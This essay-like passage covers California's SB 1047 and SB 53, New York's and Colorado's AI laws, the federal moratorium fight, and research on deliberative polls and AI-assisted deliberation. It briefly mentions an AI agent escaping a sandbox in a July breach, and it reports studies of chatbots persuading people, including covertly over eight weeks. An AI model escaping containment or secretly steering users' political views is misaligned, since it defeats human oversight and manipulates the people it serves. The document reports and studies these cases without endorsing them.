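Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May 2024.

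The fight intensified over the summer, and opponents made several claims that anyone could check against the bill's text. Some investors said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)). In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and ignored how people used them.

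| Claim | What the text provided | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Early versions made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. August amendments removed the penalty. | False |
| Startups would carry the burden | The bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from a covered model. | Mostly false, though startups that rely on large open models could have suffered indirectly |
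| The shutdown rule would end open-source AI | Developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. | False in the final version, but developers still had duties concerning modified copies |
| The bill ignored how people used a model | Size and cost decided coverage, but the duties concerned only critical harms. | Half right |
| Smaller dangerous models would escape | From 2027 an agency could change the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum. | Right |
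| The bill would stifle innovation | The text cannot settle a prediction. | Unproven |

Wiener answered many of the criticisms by amending the bill. He replaced a proposed state agency with a nine-member board and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. He made these changes partly through bargaining with companies, including Anthropic, and partly because some complaints had merit, but the changes did not win over most of the industry.

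Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" and lacked an empirical basis. A California governor cannot amend a policy bill, so he had to accept or reject it as written. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, complained in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that he had thrown away the country's best chance of responsible guardrails.

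### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question. Its leaders were Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had opposed SB 1047, so supporters of regulation had some reason to expect an unfavorable report.

The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks and issued a final version in June. It took no position on specific bills. It recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders assess risks and that the law protect whistleblowers. The final version took account of new evidence that recent models could help people do dangerous biological work. It kept the draft's main recommendations, so the comments seem to have refined the report without changing its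 direction.

Expert committees do not always provide this kind of help. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from AI committees in 18 states and found that they consistently emphasized benefits over risks and tended to discuss risks briefly and vaguely. The study judged the reports against the academic literature on AI's social harms, which itself gives some issues more weight than others. California's group had a narrower subject and a specific dispute to resolve, which probably helped.

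Wiener's next bill, SB 53, originally covered whistleblower protection and a public computing project. In July 2025, after the final report, he added requirements for transparency and incident reporting. The law Newsom signed in September differed from SB 1047 in several important ways.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Probable cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Bargaining, plus the argument about startups |
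| Main duty | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The experts' case for transparency, plus industry opposition |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Industry opposition |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Bargaining |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly bargaining, since the experts backed reporting in general |
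| Largest fine for a first violation | 10 percent of the computing cost of training | $1 million | Bargaining |

The removal of audits is the clearest case of bargaining. The experts had supported outside assessment, and Wiener's July version would have required audits from 2030, but he dropped the requirement shortly before the final vote. The maximum fine for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train also fell, from $100 million to $1 million.

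The size threshold is harder to explain. In 2024 Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models and ignored how people used them. SB 53 does the same, and its threshold is also 10^26 operations. Either the experts persuaded him that computing power was a workable test, or the threshold was not his real objection. He had warned against "stringent standards", and SB 53's standards are much less stringent, so the second explanation seems at least as likely.

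Bullock, who approves of the law's light touch, says it lets a company comply with a document that contains very little, and he gives xAI's brief, general framework as an example. The state cannot realistically make the company add more.

| Test | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate shared facts | 1: The text was public, but opponents spread false claims about it | 2: The expert report gave both sides a common starting point |
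| Real alternatives considered | 1: Legislators amended heavily, but Newsom could only sign or veto | 2: Experts and legislators compared disclosure, audits and other duties |
| Objections answered | 2: Wiener removed the perjury penalty and the new agency | 1: The law dropped unpopular duties but kept the threshold Newsom had criticized |
| Affected interests heard | 2: Companies, researchers and advocates all had a say | 1: The experts took public comments, but late bargaining removed audits |
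| Freedom to change position | 2: Democrats divided over a Democrat's bill | 2: Wiener and Newsom both moved |
| Decisions open to revision | 1: An agency could adjust part of the threshold | 2: A state department must recommend updated definitions every year |

### New York and Colorado

New York went through a similar process in a few months. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred companies from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language based on SB 53. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave a state office some power to write rules. The deal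 weakened the bill but brought New York and California close to a common standard without action by Congress.

In May 2024, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law on algorithmic discrimination but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it before that date with what Bullock calls a less onerous, more business-friendly law. Meanwhile, Polis had supported a federal moratorium of two to four years that would have covered Colorado's law.

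Colorado legislators rewrote their AI law before it had ever operated, so the rewrite is weaker evidence of openness to revision than it seems. They had two years of complaints and predictions from businesses and consumer groups, but no data on whether the law reduced discrimination or what compliance cost. The delay gave people time to debate the law, but a trial period would also have given them evidence about its effects.

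### Can a poor process produce a defensible result?

Opponents of the moratorium can fairly say that the Senate made the right decision when it rejected the measure at 4:30 a.m. in July 2025. The moratorium would have removed state rules for ten years and put nothing in their place, in a field that changes every few months. Senators knew this at the time, so the case against the moratorium does not depend on the breach of Hugging Face a year later.

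Removing the ban would also have been an easier mistake to fix than keeping it. Congress could pass a better version at any time, and Republican leaders tried again within five months. To repeal a ban that had become law, opponents would have needed 60 senators to end a filibuster, a majority of the House, and a president willing to sign the repeal. When nobody knows which policy is best, the one that is easier to undo deserves some preference.

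In July 2025, letting states keep passing AI laws had smaller and better understood drawbacks than ten years without new state rules. Supporters of the ban can fairly object that companies would spend money complying with state laws before a national rule passed, and could not recover it. State laws also gain defenders, which makes a national rule harder to pass later.

A better process did not guarantee a stronger law. SB 53 went through an expert study and a public comment period, but the final law left out audits that might have shown whether companies follow their own safety plans. Supporters of audits can still cite the experts' report when they ask legislators to add them, and Illinois has since added an audit requirement. The House debate on the moratorium produced nothing comparable for later advocates to use.

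The Senate's result also depended on luck. If Blackburn had kept her agreement with Cruz, the 47 Democrats and the three other Republicans most clearly opposed to the ban, Susan Collins, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, would have had only 50 votes, and an amendment fails on a tie. Unless one more Republican had joined them, the Senate would have kept a five-year ban with exemptions that might have been hard even for Senate lawyers to explain.

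## Do citizens judge AI policy better after information and discussion?

Marsha Blackburn changed her mind about the moratorium compromise after two days of argument over what its exemptions would do. Few voters hear a bill discussed in that much detail. For about 30 years, researchers have given small groups of citizens information about policies and time to discuss them, to find out what the public would think if it knew more. Several American projects have tried this with AI policy, though hardly any dealt with AGI.

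### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll starts as an ordinary survey of a random sample. For America in One Room, a 2019 event in Dallas with about 520 registered voters, the survey organization NORC picked home addresses at random instead of asking for volunteers, according to *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026). Participants answer questions about a list of proposals and read a briefing with arguments for and against each one. They discuss the proposals in small groups and question a panel of experts who disagree. Then they answer the same questions again. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, whereas members of a citizens' assembly usually meet for longer and write recommendations together.

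According to democracy.community, James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, says it overcomes rational ignorance because each participant has one voice in a group of about ten instead of one in millions. Participants who expect the group to listen to them have a reason to read the briefing.

Bringing hundreds of people to one city is expensive, so a Stanford team built a video platform on which groups of 8 to 15 run their own discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) explains that the software manages the queue of speakers, privately nudges people who have said little, and suggests arguments the group has barely touched. Researchers in Finland randomly assigned people to meet with a human moderator, either in person or on an ordinary video call, or to use the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar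 amounts in all three formats. But people who meet online miss the meals and coffee breaks where strangers get to know each other, and they may find it easier to drop out.

Opinions can also change between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion. A good deliberative poll therefore has a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't take part in between. Suppose support for mandatory AI testing rises from 60 to 72 percent among participants, and from 60 to 68 percent in the control group because news of a breach came out between the surveys. The deliberation then accounts for only four of the 12 points. The safest method is to recruit everyone first and choose the controls at random, as the organizers did in polls that Goyal and colleagues analyzed. If the controls are people who turned down the invitation, they may care less about politics than participants do.

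The American poll most closely tied to an actual AI law took place in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes 202 participants and 273 controls from across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. Participants considered the proposals in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or medical care.

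With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about nine points between the final answers of the national participants and controls, so the poll could easily miss a real effect of four points. That margin is about 18 points for Colorado, and about 16 for one party's supporters if they made up a third of each national group. Researchers can narrow these margins by tracking how each person's answers changed, but a poll this small is a poor way to detect modest differences between Democrats and Republicans.

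### What Americans have deliberated about

*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes the first national public assembly on AI governance in the United States. Zhang's team randomly selected 40 adults from 21 states, who met by video over eight days and heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. Members blamed individual users for misusing AI, but more of them wanted to hold developers and the organizations deploying it accountable for harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who was at fault.

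The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, runs larger and shallower exercises. In the summer of 2025 it gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments to read alone, in a survey of about 20 minutes. In this survey, 79 percent favored testing decision-making software before use, including 84 percent of Republicans, 81 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of independents.

In the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 83 percent of respondents found the first argument for testing convincing and 60 percent found the first argument against it convincing, so at least 43 percent found both convincing. The objection that convinced the most people, 69 percent, was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests.

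A legislator might answer that objection by having independent bodies do the testing. The proposal allowed either the government or an independent third party to run the tests, but the program's summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, mentions only a "government-run test". Respondents were also asked for a verdict only after the arguments, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

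In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll on AI agents. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash collaborated on it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They were more open to this if an agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action.

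| Project | Participants | Subject | Bearing on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assembly on high-risk AI | 40 | Systems using search histories, health records, face images and government data | None |
| Maryland survey, summer 2025 | 1,202 | Decision-making software, deepfakes, autonomous weapons | The briefing mentions uncontrollable AI, but none of the six main results concerns it |
| Stanford poll, October 2025 | 254, plus 340 controls | Colorado's law on predictive software | None |
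| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 | What agents should do for their users | Indirect |

The forum on agents is the most relevant to AGI policy because it asked how much an AI should do without permission. But its participants were thinking about an assistant that might pay the wrong bill. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox raises different questions, because an approval button protects users only as long as the agent waits for approval. None of the four projects asked Americans to choose between licensing frontier models, auditing them and leaving them unregulated.

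### What "better" could mean

People might judge an issue better because they know more about it. Nearly all of Zhang's 40 participants said at the end that they could tell someone what AI is and does. But people often misjudge how much they know about AI, so a quiz before and after would be stronger evidence of learning than these self-reports.

Greater knowledge of AI doesn't always make people more favorable to it. In a controlled deliberative poll published in 2024, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues found that people became more supportive of government uses of AI, such as helping to place refugees, after learning about them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, by contrast, better-informed people wanted tighter limits on superhuman systems. Both results can be right, because a person may support using AI to place refugees and still fear superhuman systems. Organizers therefore can't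 judge whether a briefing worked by whether it made the public more favorable to AI.

Consistency is another possible standard. Even if every individual has a clear ranking of the options, a group may not. Imagine three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | License | Audits | No new law |
| Ben | Audits | No new law | License |
| Cal | No new law | License | Audits |

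Two of the three prefer a license over audits, two prefer audits over no law, and two prefer no law over a license. Every option loses to one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the outcome.

Cal causes the problem because he prefers both extremes to the compromise. If discussion persuaded him that audits were less bad than a license, audits would beat both alternatives. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean reported in 2013 that deliberative polls move people toward rankings that fit on a single scale, especially on issues with low salience. AI was a low-salience issue for most of 2026.

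But Cal may have thought harder than the others. Someone who shares Bullock's doubts about auditors chosen by the companies could reasonably think that a soft audit is worse than none. Orderly opinions aren't necessarily wiser, though legislators can more easily turn them into a decision.

America in One Room is the best-known evidence that deliberation can reduce party division. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) recounts that Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of 26 highly partisan proposals. Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democrats' support for a government bond for every newborn fell from 62 to 21 percent after they looked at the cost.

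Some of that narrowing would have happened without any discussion. If researchers pick the proposals with the widest gaps, a few of those gaps will be wide partly by chance and will shrink in any second survey. The control group for the 2019 event helps to separate this shrinkage from the effect of discussion.

The parties are less divided on AI, so discussion has less division to reduce. Republicans and Democrats were three points apart on testing decision-making software. Discussion might even widen such a gap if members of the two parties found that they agreed on testing but not on who should have the power to stop a model. That would be useful for Congress to know. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reports that in a 2023 forum Meta commissioned on chatbots, the gaps that generally narrowed were between people who used AI and people who didn't.

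Counts of bipartisan agreement can overstate how often the parties agree. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the Program for Public Consultation, found that majorities of both parties supported 106 national policies, including some on AI. The program chose the policies it asked about because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them. The result therefore shows that this agreement holds across competitive states and districts, but not how often Republicans and Democrats agree in general.

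Agreement with experts is a fair standard for judging citizens' views only where the experts agree with each other. For example, experts agree that programmers don't write a model's rules by hand, so a briefing has failed if participants still think they do. Well-informed forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe have differed by a factor of more than 100, so participants' views on that question can't be checked in the same way.

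*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes leaving the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. Citizens would say how much risk society should accept, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether officials had respected those limits. For example, an assembly could have debated what evidence the government should need before forcing a company to withdraw a model, as it forced Anthropic to do in June 2026.

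### Who writes the briefing, and who pays

A briefing can influence the result without containing anything false. Before the Maryland respondents saw any argument, they read in the briefing that testing AI would be "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". The first argument in favor repeated this comparison, while the first argument against included the claim that AI programs were "nothing like new drugs". Experts from each side had reviewed the text for balance, but the neutral description still included one side's analogy.

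A briefing on AGI would be harder to write. Someone who fears losing control of AI would stress the agent's escape in the July breach, while a skeptic would stress the missing safeguards, and both accounts would be accurate. Organizers could have each camp write a briefing, then randomly assign half the participants to read each one. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, nobody could easily attribute the result to the briefing.

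A company that sponsors a deliberation could also slant the facts or narrow the agenda. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned deliberative projects, as Malkin and Alnemr document in *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*. In the November 2025 forum, academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing, and some served as experts. Their involvement guards against slanted facts, but much less against a narrow agenda.

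Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Neither question naturally prompts discussion of whether a company should release an agent at all, or who should pay when one does damage. The choice of experts also matters. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the advisory committee supplied many of the experts for a separate Meta forum on AI wearables, which involved 319 Americans.

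Companies have one advantage as sponsors, because they can act on the findings without waiting for a law. Meta, for example, could require its agents to ask before spending a user's money. For questions about regulating the companies themselves, Zhang recommends that federal science and humanities agencies fund assemblies and their evaluation. The National Science Foundation has already helped fund the Stanford platform.

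A small panel's vote is also easy to misread. In an assembly of 40, the margin of error on an even split is about 15 percentage points either way. Legislators would learn more from the group's reasons than from its vote count.

### Panels, Congress and everyone else

None of these projects bound a legislature. The year after the Stanford poll, Colorado replaced the law the poll's participants had discussed. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the new law drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, relying instead on existing civil rights law, and no longer requires companies that use the software to carry out lengthy impact assessments.

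Members of Congress sometimes hear about this research. Jay Obernolte and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, spoke at a December 2025 symposium on public attitudes to AI that the Stanford lab co-hosted, according to the Hoover Institution. But a member can welcome public opinion without changing anything. In July 2026 a survey found that voters in Colorado's 8th district backed federal AI regulation. Their representative, the Republican Gabe Evans, said he "absolutely" supported it and cited bills he had already sponsored or voted for. He also criticized Denver Democrats for "excessive regulations", according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026).

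South Korea gave a panel far more influence. In 2017 its government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors and said in advance that it would respect their answer. About 59.5 percent chose to finish them, and construction resumed.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that panels should not have this kind of power. Members of a random panel resemble the public when they arrive, but by the time they decide, they have learned things that other people haven't, and some have changed their minds as a result. Everyone else would then have to obey a conclusion they might still reject, without having heard the arguments that persuaded the panel. Lafont calls this blind deference. She does not object to panels that alert the public to an issue or challenge an existing policy, because other citizens can then judge the arguments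 for themselves.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that enthusiasts for randomly selected citizen panels overlook how real publics form and act. It also argues that President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France, the most prominent attempt to reduce discontent this way, appear to have failed.

One reply in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* is that journalists and campaigners could spread a panel's reasons as well as its verdict. In Oregon's version of this, panels of about 20 voters have studied some of the state's ballot measures and written a page of findings and arguments for the official voters' pamphlet. Readers remain free to disagree. A congressional committee could commission a similar page before voting on an AI bill. This would meet most of Lafont's objection, but members could still ignore the page.

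Fishkin and the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman would go further and let everyone deliberate, on a national holiday before each major election. Deliberation on that scale is a long way off. The Stanford platform hosted just over 30,000 people worldwide between 2018 and 2025, equivalent to about one in 9,000 American adults.

### Could AI make deliberation cheaper?

Chatbots can already hold millions of conversations at once, so they might give far more people something like the experience of a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested this with 4,088 Americans recruited online. Each person was assigned one of 12 topics from earlier Stanford polls, and half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six leading chatbots, for about ten minutes on average. The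 rest were a control group and chatted about travel.

About 44 percent of those who discussed the topic with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls, a pattern that did not appear in the control group. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale, while the chatbots left it about the same. Perhaps people need to hear from someone in the other party for the gap to narrow, and in a private chat they don't.

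The result also doesn't prove that chatbots improve judgment. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a chatbot could produce the same shift in a quite different way. A bias shared by the polls' briefings and the chatbots' training would also have moved people in the same direction.

Busy citizens might prefer to send an AI agent to speak for them. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. They could join the discussion, let an agent interview them and speak on their behalf, or give their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred joining the discussion and liked the single AI least. Sending an agent closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and joining the discussion.

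People also revised their own policy views more when they took part themselves, so someone who sends an agent loses some of the benefit of deliberating. In this experiment, however, those who took part talked with four AI agents, not with other citizens. In a separate test with invented people, agents running on one of Anthropic's Claude models had more influence than agents running on four rival models. If that held among real citizens, people's influence could depend on which AI they used.

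Anthis's team also had agents draft rules for swarms of AI agents, a subject much closer to AGI than anything the American panels discussed. The agents, again speaking for invented people, agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. Real citizens would probably have disagreed more.

Replacing people entirely with AI has worked badly so far. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compared AI stand-ins with real respondents on nearly 300 questions and found an average error of 12 points. Only 3 percent of the stand-ins answered that they had heard a lot about data centers, against 25 percent of real adults. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes an attempt to rerun the South Korean reactor poll with agents built from real respondents' records. After the agents debated, fewer than half of those that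 took a side supported finishing the reactors, so the simulated panel would have canceled them.

AI can also distort what real participants said. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighborhood. An automated summary might merge those 200 into a general point about "community impact" or omit them. Private companies own most AI tools for public deliberation, and no recognized body certifies them. Organizers could at least show participants how the software classified their comments and let them correct any errors.

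The bigger danger is an AI that sets out to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In an earlier study of about 77,000 people, Hackenburg's team found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants could therefore become more certain but less well informed after talking to such a chatbot.

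Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

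Hidden persuasion might work better on an unfamiliar issue like licensing frontier models than on economic policy, which most people have heard argued about all their lives, but nobody has tested this. For now, a slight slant in an AI moderator is probably a smaller risk to a deliberative poll than an eloquent AI advocate that nobody answers. If one side brings such an advocate, the other side needs one too, and someone has to check both advocates' facts.
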